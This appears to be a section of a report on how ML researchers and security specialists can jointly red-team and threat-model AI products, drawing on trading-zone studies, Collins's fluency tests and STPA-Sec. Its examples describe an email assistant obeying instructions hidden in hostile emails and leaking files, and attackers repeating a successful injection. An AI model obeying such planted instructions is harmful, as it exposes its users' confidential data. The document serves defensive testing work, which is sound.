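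Theorists had a reason to adopt the engineers' shortcuts, because deadlines made a rough answer now more useful than an exact one a year later. The two groups could settle arguments with hardware, because an engineer could build a piece of waveguide and see whether it behaved as the theorist had calculated. By the end of the war the laboratory employed 3,900 people and had delivered equipment worth $25 million to the armed forces.

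The Rad Lab's physicists and engineers developed a joint language, as in an interlanguage trading zone, but remained separate professions, as in a fractionated one, so the lab does not fit neatly into any one of the four kinds. Physicists who planned laboratories after the war kept both features. At Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, theorists worked on their own subjects and met the experimenters in the cafeteria and at a joint seminar every Friday. ML researchers and security specialists could also share a room and a small technical language for one project without merging permanently.

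### Projects that end

Lenfle and Söderlund, who study management, call projects like the Rad Lab temporary trading zones. Such a project brings several disciplines together to solve a problem that is new to all of them, so its members can't rely on routines. They have to create an interlanguage, which includes words, project management tools such as schedules and milestones, and physical objects such as prototypes and drawings. A joint AI test might need a definition of a successful attack, a date after which nobody changes the model, and a copy of the product that both groups can attack.

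They divide the life of such a project into five phases:

1. **Creation.** Managers set up the project, bring people together and state its purpose.
2. **Confrontation.** The experts find out how much they disagree. Lenfle and Söderlund place Schwinger's first, over-complicated rules here.
3. **Emergence.** Members try out metaphors, formulas and prototypes, and some of them catch on, as the equivalent circuits did.
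4. **Application.** Members use the new language to get work done, and correct it as they go.
5. **Institutionalisation.** Other people take the language up. The waveguide circuits went into a handbook in 1951, after the laboratory had closed.

If this is right, managers should expect quarrels early on, and a manager who cancels a project at the first serious one may be stopping it just before it becomes useful. It also suggests that a two-week red-team exercise between strangers could end during the confrontation phase. Keeping the same people together for several exercises would give them time to get past it.

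The evidence for the five phases is thin. Lenfle and Söderlund call their model exploratory and say it rests on a small number of cases. They derived it largely from the Rad Lab, so its fit with the Rad Lab doesn't confirm it.

Lenfle and Söderlund also cite a case that went badly, the Time Projection Chamber, a Stanford project that ran from 1974 to 1985. Its experts worked in different places, never developed a joint language and fell behind schedule. The project manager wrote in a memo that next time they should "build a circus tent to house everyone". Distance probably did harm, but the project also lacked the Rad Lab's wartime urgency, so the comparison can't show how much of the trouble came from distance. Lenfle and Söderlund leave open whether people who work far apart can create an interlanguage. That question matters for AI testing whenever the testers and the model's developers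 work for different organisations.

### Where the comparison with radar fails

Everyone at the Rad Lab wanted working radar soon. The people involved in testing an AI product may want different things. The researchers who built it may hope to release it this month, the security specialists may want to delay it, and the company's managers may prefer not to learn about a flaw they can't afford to fix. Sitting together makes such a conflict easier to discuss but doesn't remove it.

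Radar builders could also tell quickly whether a set worked, because the aircraft appeared on the screen or it didn't. When testers find no failures in an AI product, it may be safe or they may have tested it badly, so a joint team can use a poor method for a long time without noticing. The team can partly check its method by planting a flaw in a copy of the product and seeing whether the testers find it.

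Waveguides were also easier to reduce to a number than models are. Suppose a joint team wants an equivalent circuit for an email assistant. ML researchers find that it follows hidden instructions in 2 per cent of hostile test emails, and security specialists find that a filter stops 90 per cent of the files that the assistant wrongly tries to send. If every instruction asks for a file, the team can multiply 2 per cent by the 10 per cent that get past the filter and predict that 1,000 hostile emails will leak about two files.

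The prediction holds only if the emails that fool the assistant are no better than average at getting files past the filter. But an attacker can keep trying until one email both fools the assistant and gets files past the filter, and then send it 1,000 times. A metal plate, by contrast, reflects the same share of the power whoever sends the wave. The team could still use a failure rate as a common measure, but it would have to test the assistant and the filter together, and measure the rate again whenever the model changed or attackers found a new method.

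### Whether AI red teams should join cyber red teams

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming and should join it. Cyber red teams would add people who know AI, and AI red teams would adopt the procedures of cyber red teams.

Their best argument is about how attackers behave. Most AI products consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and an attacker goes for whichever part is weakest. A team that tests only the model or only the software is not imitating an attacker. Testing both separately is not enough, because parts that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. For example, an assistant may occasionally obey an instruction hidden in an email, which does no harm if it can only write summaries. A file server may correctly hand files to any program that has permission. If someone gives the assistant that permission,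 a stranger can steal files by email. Engineers can also build a secure system from insecure parts by putting the right controls around them, and testers who know only about models can't judge those controls.

They also point out that security specialists already have much of what AI red teams lack. Collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit bring together many well-maintained attack tools, while AI red-teaming tools are mostly research code that few people maintain. Cyber red teaming has absorbed new technologies before, including the internet, cloud services and internet-connected devices. Expanding it to cover AI would probably be cheaper than building AI red teaming from scratch.

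One objection is that many AI flaws have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues reply that this is also true of some older flaws. Engineers can't generally repair Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to direct internet traffic, is insecure by design and too widely used to replace. For such flaws, security specialists block the attacks they know about, make other attacks harder to carry out and add layers of defence.

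Cyber red teams would also have to change. Sinha and colleagues want them to consult psychologists when a test covers mental health and virologists when it covers biological weapons. They also want testing methods that allow for a model's unpredictability and look for rare failures. Three of the seven authors work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which publishes a guide to coordinated disclosure. These three know the existing security institutions well and may be inclined to favour them.

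According to Sinha and colleagues, the opponents want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They think AI is different in kind from other software, and that treating AI red teaming as cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues give this view a single paragraph, but other parts of their paper could be used to make a stronger case for it.

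Conventional software and AI models fail in different ways. Common software flaws come from specific mistakes, such as failing to check what a user types, and a programmer can often correct them with a small change. A model may fail because of training data whose effect appears only much later, and often nobody can explain why it failed. Researchers have tried for over a decade to stop altered images from fooling image classifiers, with little progress. Sinha and colleagues assert that AI vulnerabilities do not differ in kind from software vulnerabilities, but this is hard to reconcile with their own list of new failure modes.

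The victims may be different too. Cyber red teams focus mainly on harm to the organisation that owns the system. In the procedures that Sinha and colleagues recommend, that organisation decides what a test covers, and the red team puts the organisation's goals first. This makes sense for a bank testing its own network, because the bank would bear much of the loss. It makes less sense for a company whose chatbot may worsen a user's depression, because the company could leave that harm out of the test.

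Another risk is that habits become fixed too early. Sinha and colleagues use the Border Gateway Protocol to argue that engineers should settle on secure designs for AI before insecure ones take hold. The same history could support the opponents. If AI companies adopt a reporting form made for software flaws, they may find it as hard to replace as the protocol once everyone depends on it.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The argument about attackers is a good reason to test the model and the software together, but two teams with separate managers can do that in a joint exercise. That argument also has little bearing on harms that no attacker causes, and the opponents' case is strongest for those harms. Their case is weak for an assistant that can open and send files, because the assistant's worst failures happen through ordinary software.

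Records of real incidents could settle part of the dispute. If most serious failures of AI products involve both the model and the software around it, teams that test them separately will keep missing the worst problems. But a merger would add little if most of these failures involve only what the model tells its users. Someone could also run a trial in which a mixed team and two separate teams test the same product, with the same access and total hours, and then compare the serious failures they find. Companies that have merged their teams could check whether they now spend much less time on harms that have no attacker, as opponents of merging fear.

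Until someone collects this evidence, the case for joint tests is stronger than the case for joint institutions. A product that can send files or run programs needs both kinds of tester at the same time. People who study how a chatbot treats distressed users have less need to share a manager or a reporting form with the security team.

### Which form to choose

The choice depends mostly on how new the problem is, how often the groups need each other and whether the product's owner wants the test. An organisation may need more than one form, for example separate teams for routine tests and a temporary project for a new kind of product. None of the studies above compared these forms on an AI system, so the table contains judgements based on the cases and arguments in this section.

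| Conditions | Suitable form | Cost | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The groups need each other every week, and most serious failures involve both the model and the software | Merged team | Years of hiring and training | One group's methods take over, or the team loses touch with both fields |
| The product is of a new kind, and neither group's methods cover it | Temporary joint project, with everyone in one place if possible | Several people's full time for months | The project ends while its members are still arguing |
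| The groups often need each other's judgement but have plenty of separate work | Separate teams with go-betweens | A long apprenticeship for each go-between | The only go-between leaves |
| The tests are routine, and both groups agree on what the results mean | Separate teams with shared documents | Regular work to keep the documents current | The groups read the same document differently, and nobody notices |
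| The owner would not otherwise allow a serious test | Test imposed by a regulator | Inspectors, legal work and some hostility | The owner does the minimum, and the testers miss what nobody tells them |
| One group already knows how to solve the problem, such as protecting the server that stores a model | That group's methods for everyone | Retraining for the other group | People apply the methods to problems they don't fit |

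## Training and testing people who understand both fields

Any form of collaboration needs some machine learning researchers and security specialists who can follow each other's reasoning. Otherwise, each group can do its own part correctly and the combined result can still be misleading.

### Misreading the other group's results

*Why Trade?* (Baird and Cohen, 1999) describes a case from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which doctors use to see soft tissue inside the body. A new feature meant to shorten scans led to substantial misdiagnosis.

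A faster MRI scan can mislead a doctor. The scanner measures radio signals from the body and computes an image from them. Taking fewer measurements saves time, but the computer then can't reproduce sharp boundaries exactly. Where bright fluid meets darker tissue, as at the edge of the spinal cord, the image may show faint parallel lines that correspond to nothing in the patient. A doctor can mistake such a line for a syrinx, a fluid-filled cavity in the cord.

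A doctor who knows only anatomy has no reason to doubt the cavity on the scan. A physicist knows that the scanner can produce false lines, but may not know that doctors are diagnosing a disease from them. Someone who understands both how the scanner makes an image and what doctors look for in it is best placed to recognise the error.

The same thing could happen in a test of an AI system. Suppose ML researchers speed up their test of an email assistant by stopping each run after ten steps, and the number of leaked files falls. A security specialist who doesn't know about the limit may report that the assistant has become safer. The researchers know about the limit, but may not know that a patient attacker would be willing to take twelve steps.

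Baird and Cohen also describe a technical error in MRI machines. Correcting it caused a crisis because radiologists preferred the flawed machines. Perhaps they had learned to read the flawed images. So a group that relies on another group's tool may resist a repair it doesn't understand.

Baird and Cohen mainly argue that trade, in Galison's sense, can't keep this kind of cooperation stable unless it takes place in a gift economy, where people share what they have without agreeing on a price each time. Their reasons are that profit did not give the MRI community enough of a common purpose, that it is a poor foundation for trust, and that knowledge stops benefiting others if its owners treat it only as a source of profit. One of their cases fits this argument well. The accepted view of chronic back pain helped bring in money for MRI at first, but MRI eventually invalidated that view. People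 who cared only about sales would have had little reason to look for such a result.

A single technology can't show that all scientific cooperation needs gifts. Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, who worked as outsiders in laboratories, take a view closer to Galison's in *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (2013). They say that the people in a laboratory must see some benefit in giving a newcomer their time. But a security specialist might answer an ML colleague's basic questions for months before learning anything useful in return. An employer who doesn't want to depend on generosity can count that teaching as part of the specialist's job.

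### What people learn by talking

Reading about a field can make people feel they understand it before they can take part in its arguments. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) illustrates the difference with an argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave detection project LIGO.

Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already shown that engineers could reduce unwanted noise to the necessary level. The full-sized instrument would be 100 times longer, and the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument. It had not, and the full-sized instrument would need it. Collins then asked whether adding it might create noise that nobody had seen in the prototype. "Of course," said Barish, but he thought such noise would be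 tedious to remove rather than a fundamental obstacle.

Once readers have followed Barish's point, Collins challenges them to work out what to ask next. If they can't, they have understood an explanation but can't yet use it. An ML researcher might face a similar challenge when a security specialist says that a file server checks the permissions of every request. A fluent researcher would ask whose permissions the server checks when the request comes from the email assistant.

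Talking to people in a field also teaches a newcomer whom to take seriously. Joseph Weber was a physicist whose claims to have detected gravitational waves had caused a long controversy. In 1996 he published a paper linking his signals to bursts of gamma rays, which looked like a major discovery to an outsider. Collins asked physicists about the paper and found that none of them had read it, because they had stopped trusting Weber's results. Nearly 20 years later, the paper still passed the automatic checks of a large preprint server.

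Collins calls this kind of judgement domain-specific discrimination. An ML researcher without it may spend a week on a security company's alarming report that every security specialist ignores, and a security specialist may do the same with a jailbreak paper that ML researchers ignore. The judgement can also be unfair, since a community may ignore a newcomer who is right. A go-between should therefore learn which sources specialists distrust and why.

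Estimates of how long this takes vary. Collins once wrote of "months or years", and Collins and Evans say one or two years is normal for researchers who study a community from the inside.

### Collins's two tests

Collins has twice used an imitation game to test his own fluency. In the game, a judge reads answers and tries to tell a real member of a group from someone imitating one. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2017) describes both tests.

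In the mid-2000s, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which another physicist and Collins each answered. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two thought he was the physicist. *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy, 2014) reports that Collins's colleague Robert Evans, who knew a lot about the subject but had not spent time with the physicists, did not pass. That fits the idea that fluency comes from immersion, though two people are too few to establish it.

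Around 2015, when Collins had been going to only about one of the physicists' meetings a year, he took a longer test. It had eight questions, such as what kinds of noise a detector avoids by being underground. Nine people answered them:

- three gravitational-wave physicists
- three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department
- two social scientists who knew Collins's work
- Collins

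Markers received all 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 ("Does not know GW physics") to 4 ("Knows GW physics"). The maximum total was 32, and the table gives average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
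| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists in the department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists judged that Collins did almost as well as they did, and that the other physicists did only slightly better than the social scientists. The most successful of the other physicists had relied on seminars, papers read for review and policy committees, and magazine articles. So people can work close to a field for years, and know a good deal about neighbouring subjects, without becoming fluent in it. The same may be true of an ML researcher who sits near the security team.

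Markers also need to know the field. The two social scientists who were unfamiliar with Collins's work gave every group between 17 and 20 points. Collins later asked two physicists from a university that did little gravitational-wave research to mark the answers. One clearly preferred the specialists' answers to everyone else's, including Collins's, but the other's marks were close to random. A manager who knows neither machine learning nor security cannot rely on an impressive conversation to identify a fluent employee.

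The right-hand column contains a sign that Collins's fluency had faded. He gave himself 28 points and the specialists only 23, partly because he thought they had all misunderstood the question about underground detectors. He believed the main problem was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors, and that a shallow tunnel would be enough to avoid this. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but Collins did not know that physicists had since found that the air had little effect and that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Avoiding those would require a much deeper tunnel.

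He thinks a short conversation would have corrected technical mistakes like this one, but that his knowledge of the people would take years to restore. When LIGO made its first detection in September 2015, he saved 104 of the physicists' emails from two days. They came from 45 people, of whom he roughly knew 20. A few years before, he would have known perhaps 40, and would have had a better idea of how seriously to take each message. A go-between who spends a year with the other group therefore needs to keep attending that group's meetings after returning to their own team.

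### What the critics say

These tests are small. Collins is the only person who took both, and he also ran the second and reported its results. If one of the three specialists had scored eight points lower, their average would have fallen to about 24, just below his. The rules of the seven-question test also helped him. The organisers banned mathematical and personal questions, edited the answers to hide differences in style, and told judges to focus on the technical content.

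Collins and Evans acknowledge these limits and call such experiments "complicated and messy". They have also tested groups, and found that blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk, while most sighted people hear little from blind people.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can understand a practice through talk alone. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, argue that Collins misunderstands the body's role in knowledge. Collins and Evans reply that a group could not have a language of tennis if none of its members played, but an individual could learn that language from players without ever holding a racket. They suggest, as a bold conjecture, that such a person could match a player's fluency in any test that uses only language.

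The conjecture is hard to test because someone who fails may have had too little conversation, and someone who passes may have picked up some practice. Collins and Evans mention research by Ribeiro in which people with more practical experience understood a field better, but point out that such people usually also hear more conversation among its specialists. An employer doesn't need to settle this, because a trainee who helps with the other group's work will get both conversation and practice.

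Critics also disagree about how widely to apply the idea of interactional expertise. Selinger and Mix say that Collins makes it too broad by treating activists, sociologists, journalists and some science administrators as equivalent. According to Collins and Evans, Goddiksen would count classroom teaching as a source of interactional expertise. They reply that students learn to talk about science as teachers present it, not as researchers talk about it. A two-day course on security would have the same weakness.

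Plaisance and Kennedy think that relying on the imitation game makes the idea too narrow. Their example is AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research and got scientists to change how they ran drug trials. The activists argued that an experimental drug with bad side effects might be better than none for people with a fatal illness and no other treatment. They might have failed an imitation game because they disagreed with the doctors and spoke differently. Plaisance and Kennedy would instead ask whether someone can "interact interestingly" with specialists. They quote Selinger and Mix, who similarly suggest that a conversation may prove someone's expertise if both sides change their minds about something.

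Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing the game a requirement. But they do expect anyone who claims fluency to consider which questions they would fail and whether those failures matter. Without some minimum standard, they say, strong feelings could pass for technical knowledge. Their example is parents who were convinced that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism.

Plaisance and Kennedy focus mostly on who should have a say in scientific decisions, while Collins and Evans focus mostly on who can judge a technical claim. A team choosing a go-between needs someone who can judge technical claims, so some kind of test makes sense. But Plaisance and Kennedy are right that sounding like a specialist isn't what makes a go-between useful. An ML researcher who has adopted all the security team's opinions may no longer notice what the team overlooks.

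### A fluency test for ML and security staff

ML researchers and security specialists could adapt Collins's eight-question test. The questions below test judgement, because a candidate can memorise definitions. Nobody has tried them out. A real test should have at least eight questions on each field, written by people who currently work in it.

| Asked by | Question | A fluent answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
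| Security specialist | A developer wants to stop our email assistant leaking files by telling it never to send them outside the company. Is that enough? | No. A hidden instruction might override that one. Remove the assistant's permission to send files, or have other software check each one. |
| Security specialist | A scan of our server finds 300 flaws, 12 of them "critical". You have one day. Where do you start? | Ask which flaws an outsider can reach, whether attackers already use them and what the server holds. The label alone doesn't decide it. |
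| Security specialist | A stranger logged in last night to the machine that stores our model. Do you switch it off? | Not without asking the incident responders, because that could destroy evidence. They may prefer to cut its network connection. |
| Security specialist | An unknown person sends three lines and a working attack. A famous firm sends 40 pages and no way to repeat its result. Which do you read first? | The three lines, because the team can check them in minutes. |
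| ML researcher | A jailbreak worked yesterday but failed today. Has someone fixed it? | Perhaps not. The model's answers vary by chance, so try it many times, and check whether the model or its filters have changed. |
| ML researcher | We trained the model on your 500 attack prompts, and now it refuses all of them. Are you satisfied? | No. It may have learned only those prompts. Try new ones, and check that it still answers harmless requests. |
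| ML researcher | Why can't we find the part of the model that causes this failure and delete it? | Many parts usually contribute, and each may also do something useful. A change could have side effects, so test it widely. |
| ML researcher | A paper reports that its attack works 95 per cent of the time. What do you check before you warn your manager? | Which models it used, how many attempts it allowed, who judged success and whether anyone outside the group has repeated it. |

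Specialists in each field should mark the answers of candidates from the other. They should also receive answers from two or three people who do the work and two or three who are new to it. All the answers should be anonymous and in random order. Each marker gives every answer 1 to 4 points, as in Collins's test. A candidate who disagrees with the usual view should get full marks if the answer shows that they understand that view and have a good reason to reject it.

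Collins took the seven-question test by email. That would not work now, because a language model can write convincing answers to all the questions in the table. It would be better to ask each question aloud, with a follow-up, and give the markers a transcript with signs of personal style removed.

The raw score means little, since some markers are stricter than others. A more useful figure is how far the candidate has come from the beginners' average towards the specialists':

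(candidate − beginners) / (specialists − beginners)

Using the specialists' marks from Collins's second test, and treating the social scientists as beginners, his figure is (25 − 17) / (27 − 17), or 0.8. If security specialists average 28 in an eight-question test, beginners average 16 and an ML researcher gets 25, the researcher's figure is (25 − 16) / (28 − 16), or 0.75. If specialists and beginners get nearly the same marks, there is a problem with the questions or the markers, and the organisers should discard the result.

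With so few people, a difference between scores of 0.75 and 0.8 means nothing. The individual answers are more informative. An ML researcher who does well on every question except the one about the stranger's login could spend a few days with the incident responders before becoming the go-between.

Passing the test doesn't show that someone can do the other group's work or entitle them to overrule the people who can. Collins held his own against Barish, but accepted that the decision about noise belonged to Barish, who was responsible for the instrument. A pass also doesn't show whether the candidate's colleagues will listen to them. The result goes out of date, probably faster in AI than in gravitational-wave physics, so an annual test with new questions seems sensible.

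### Secondments, paired work and incident reviews

A secondment, in which someone joins the other team for several months, comes closest to the way Collins learned. Six months of full-time work gives them roughly 900 hours with that team, but they may fall behind in their own field.

Gorman and colleagues describe similar arrangements. In one, Shannon Conley, a political scientist with no knowledge of genetics, spent three months in a genetics laboratory in Vancouver. Conley could not make sense of the laboratory's jargon through web searches, and its members at first feared that Conley had come to "dig up" dirt on them. An ML team might well suspect a visiting security specialist of being an auditor, so the team's manager and the visitor's manager should both say in advance what the visitor will report and to whom.

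Conley gained the laboratory's trust by learning to do some of its work. A postdoctoral researcher taught her the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, using a one-page form for recording each sample and its chemicals. He photographed one of her results as an example for others, and she later taught the method to a doctoral student elsewhere. In return, he learned some sociology from her and began to explain to his colleagues how outsiders might see the laboratory.

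An ML researcher and a security specialist can work as a pair without either of them changing teams. They could spend half a day each week, or about 180 hours a year, testing the same assistant, with the researcher attempting the break-in and the specialist measuring the model's failure rate. Each would learn what the other finds difficult. But each would hear only one person's opinions, and so would learn less than on a secondment about whom others in that person's field trust.

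Newcomers may also improve the work. Erik Fisher, a humanities scholar, asked researchers in an engineering laboratory how they made decisions, and his questions prompted one of them to try a different chemical, which gave a better yield and fouled the instruments less. Gorman, a psychologist, helped to supervise a student in materials science, and the other supervisor told him that thinking about social goals had improved the science. Both cases are encouraging, but Gorman and Conley co-wrote the chapter that reports them, and it does not compare any of the laboratories with one that had no visitor.

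In a joint incident review, machine learning researchers and security specialists examine a real failure together and work out what each group missed. *Visual expertise as embodied practice* (Ivarsson, 2017) examines a similar discussion, in which radiologists and radiation physicists tried to identify and describe problems with a new chest imaging technology. Such reviews require few resources and show people how the other group reasons about a case that matters to both. However, a two-hour monthly review provides only 24 hours a year, and people who expect blame will say little. Reviews are probably better for maintaining fluency in the other field than for acquiring it.

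None of these studies measured how fluent people became, so the ranking by hours is only a guess. According to the chapter, Gorman was "almost certainly well below" Collins's level after working on the materials project for parts of two years, but he never took a test. An organisation could learn more by giving the fluency test before and after each kind of training. It could also test staff who receive no training, since people who work on the same product may pick up some of the other group's language. To find out whether fluency is useful enough to justify the training, it would also need to check whether teams with a fluent member find more serious flaws, or misread fewer results, than teams without one.

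## Writing one threat model together

Once machine learning researchers and security specialists can follow each other's reasoning, they can write a joint threat model, in which they agree on what could go wrong and what they will test. Safety and security engineers in industrial plants have tried to do something similar for years.

### Accidents and attacks in industrial plants

At a chemical plant, a safety engineer may worry that a stuck valve will make a tank overflow, while a security engineer may worry that someone will open the valve over the internet.

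Safety engineers often treat failures as random. Suppose records show that a valve sticks once in 1,000 fillings. If an engineer fits a second such valve behind it and the two fail independently, both should stick on the same filling about once in a million fillings. That calculation is useless against an attacker who has reached the computer that controls both valves. Koelsch (2020), in *Cybersecurity Lessons from Safety*, adds that designers have no comparable statistics for attacks, because attackers keep changing their methods.

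The two groups also differ on when their work ends. A manager at the safety company Hima told Koelsch that companies usually do safety "once" and then check that the measures still work, whereas security work has to continue because the threats change. Certification can turn this difference into a conflict. In *Resolving Conflicts Between PSIRT and Safety Teams* (Tahara, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), a safety leader at a Japanese manufacturer explains that correcting a product after shipment requires expensive retesting for the certificate. A company may therefore hesitate to install a security patch, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

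One group's protection can interfere with the other's. A security leader at another manufacturer told Tahara and colleagues that the company wanted to encrypt messages between machines but could not risk even a momentary stop. The proposed compromise was a hash, which leaves the message readable but shows whether it has changed. Without a secret key, though, an attacker can change the message and recompute the hash, just as with a checksum.

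In 2000, a disgruntled contractor attacked the control system of the water authority in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and caused sewage spills. According to Stuart Madnick, an MIT professor whom Koelsch interviewed, the attack had gone on for three months, but the staff blamed bad luck and did not consider an attack.

Many plants still keep safety and security work apart. Ylönen, Tugnoli and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated management of safety and security in Seveso sites*, drew on 23 interviews about European plants that hold dangerous substances and found that they assess safety and security risks essentially separately. Evripidou, Ani and colleagues (2023), in *Drawing on the Success of Developing a Safety Culture*, interviewed 35 security professionals in British industry. Many copied the safety team's methods, but the researchers saw little integration. One obstacle was that safety risks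 are easier to see. A security chief thought most people would step in if a colleague were hanging off a ladder but would say nothing about an unlocked laptop.

### Starting from losses: STPA-Sec

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that happen even when no part has broken. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended it to attacks and called the result STPA-Sec. It has four main steps:

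1. List the losses that nobody will accept, such as a collision.
2. List the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
3. Draw who or what controls each part, including people and organisations, and look for unsafe commands. A command can be unsafe because someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
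4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, including an attack.

The method suits joint work because it doesn't distinguish accidents from attacks until the fourth step. Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, applied it to a remotely operated model boat three metres long. One unsafe command was a speed change that reaches the boat too late. A safety engineer might think of a weak Wi-Fi signal and a security engineer of jamming, but both can discuss what the boat should do when it loses contact.

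The researchers compared STPA-Sec with two other joint methods. They found more hazards with it than with a method that examines components one by one, especially hazards that arise when parts or people interact. STPA-Sec was also slow, and drawing the control structure alone took 30 hours. They applied all three methods in turn to the same boat, so what they learned from the first may have helped them with the others. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) gives firmer evidence about the original STPA, but covers only safety. Among 21 students in Stuttgart, those using STPA produced more thorough analyses than those using two older methods, but took longer.

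STPA-Sec can miss attacks that only copy information, because the analyst looks for attacks that could cause an unsafe command. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, analysed the boat again using a data-flow diagram, which shows where information enters, travels and stays. With it they found five more threats, mostly from missing encryption. They also reported finding more safety risks when they analysed security first, but they had already studied the boat once, and people usually find more on a second look.

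Other evidence is thin. Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević, in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, reviewed 33 papers on joint methods published from 2012 to 2017. They classified 27 as relying on examples or case studies, five as purely conceptual (including the original STPA-Sec paper) and one as an empirical study. The US Air Force has told all its new cyber defence teams to use a variant of STPA-Sec, according to Sustainability Leaders Network's *William Young*, a profile of its inventor. This shows that a large organisation finds the method usable, but not that it prevents attacks. Span (2025), in *Eliciting Cybersecurity Goals for Cyber-Physical System Conceptual Design*, admits that a related method also lacks long-term data showing that it made working systems more secure.

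Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a published safety case for an AI agent and concluded that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The resulting list includes an accident, in which the tool emails a report with unresolved errors, and an attack, in which someone alters the description of a system to steer the analysis. These examples suggest that STPA can cover both accidental and deliberate causes for an AI system, but they don't show whether an ML team and a security team would use it well together.

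### Cards for hidden assumptions

BSI, the British standards organisation, tried a simpler approach in its *Technical Guide* (2025), which contains 24 cards about assumptions that safety and security engineers commonly make. Each card covers why the assumption matters, how to tell whether an organisation is making it, and what to do instead.

One card covers the assumption that a system is deterministic and that engineers can therefore predict its failures from the past failure rates of its parts. Another covers the assumption that failures come only from malice. BSI's example is a technician who plugs a wireless adapter into a machine to update it, gets called away and forgets it, which gives an attacker a way in. A third covers the assumption that the other discipline has done its part perfectly. BSI advises teams to write down their assumptions at every stage and test each other's.

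BSI also rejects a compromise between certifying once and patching constantly, in which a company leaves its safety system unchanged and surrounds it with security measures that it keeps updating. According to BSI, this can't work effectively, partly because continuing security restricts the design of the safety system itself.

The cards draw on the experience of specialists from public and private organisations. Nobody appears to have compared teams that use them with teams that don't, so it is unclear whether they reduce accidents or attacks. They are easy to try, though, and an AI team could easily write its own. Good first cards would be "The model will behave tomorrow as it did today" and "someone else has checked the mail server".

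### A procedure for conflicts

Tahara and colleagues focus on conflicts between safety and security measures. In their framework, each team continues its own analyses under its own standards. As soon as one team's measure harms the other's, the teams take the problem to a shared forum. There they describe their concerns, turn them into diagrams or proposals, combine these with company records, such as those of past incidents, and try out a solution. Senior managers have to state that safety and security matter equally, and appoint people to coordinate the teams. A company can begin with a small task force and set up a permanent body later.

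The researchers checked the framework in January 2025 by questioning seven people at five large Japanese suppliers. One described safety and security as "different religions". Most said their company had almost nobody who could mediate between the two. Some reported few conflicts, but explained that the teams assessed risks separately and that security staff found it hard to argue once someone had raised a safety risk. A lack of open conflict may therefore only mean that one side has stopped objecting.

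These interviews are good evidence that the problem exists in some companies, but not that the framework solves it, because none of the companies tried the framework for the study. Five of the seven people interviewed worked in security and only one led a safety team, which may have affected their account of whose concerns were given lower priority.

None of the three approaches has passed a fair test with mixed teams. Still, each deals with a different weakness of joint work. STPA-Sec gives the teams a common starting point, the cards bring out what each side takes for granted, and the Japanese framework gives them somewhere to take a dispute. The following procedure for AI systems combines them, and it too is untested:

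1. List losses that both sides accept.
2. Draw the whole system.
3. Consider three sources of harm: an outside attacker, a user who misuses the system, and the model's own unintended behaviour.
4. State what each source can do and by which routes.
5. Rank the threats.
6. Record exclusions and disagreements.
7. Set a date for revision.

### Losses and the whole system

Suppose a company wants to give each of its 500 employees an assistant that reads their email and can send email for them. The company and its figures are illustrative.

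Listing losses takes longer than it sounds. Madnick told Koelsch that most executives stumble when he asks for their most important business functions, and that they often change their minds later. It helps to insist that a loss is something a person or organisation suffers. "The model obeys a hidden instruction" does not qualify, and neither does "an attacker gets into the mailbox", because each describes a step on the way to a loss. The two groups might agree on these four:

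- Confidential information reaches someone who should not have it.
- Someone acts on a false message sent from an employee's account.
- An important message disappears or goes unanswered.
- A message from the assistant distresses the person who receives it.

The team then needs two drawings of the system. One shows who controls what. An employee instructs the assistant, the assistant tells the mail server to send a message, and the employee can check the sent folder. The team can go through the ways the send command might be unsafe. The assistant might send a message it shouldn't, or fail to send one it should. It might send a draft before the employee has finished editing it, or keep replying in a conversation after the employee has told it to stop.

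The other drawing shows how data moves. A stranger's email enters the mailbox, and the model reads it together with the employee's instructions. The drawing should also include attachments, the address book, the model supplier's servers and the logs. The ML researchers may want to keep a copy of everything the assistant reads for a month to study its mistakes, but a security specialist will see a second copy of the company's mail that someone could steal.

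A joint team could easily overlook this kind of problem. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found that researchers study how security affects safety much more often than the reverse. For every measure against accidents, the team should ask whether it helps an attacker. BSI also warns that companies often have incomplete records of their own systems, so someone should compare the drawings with the running system.

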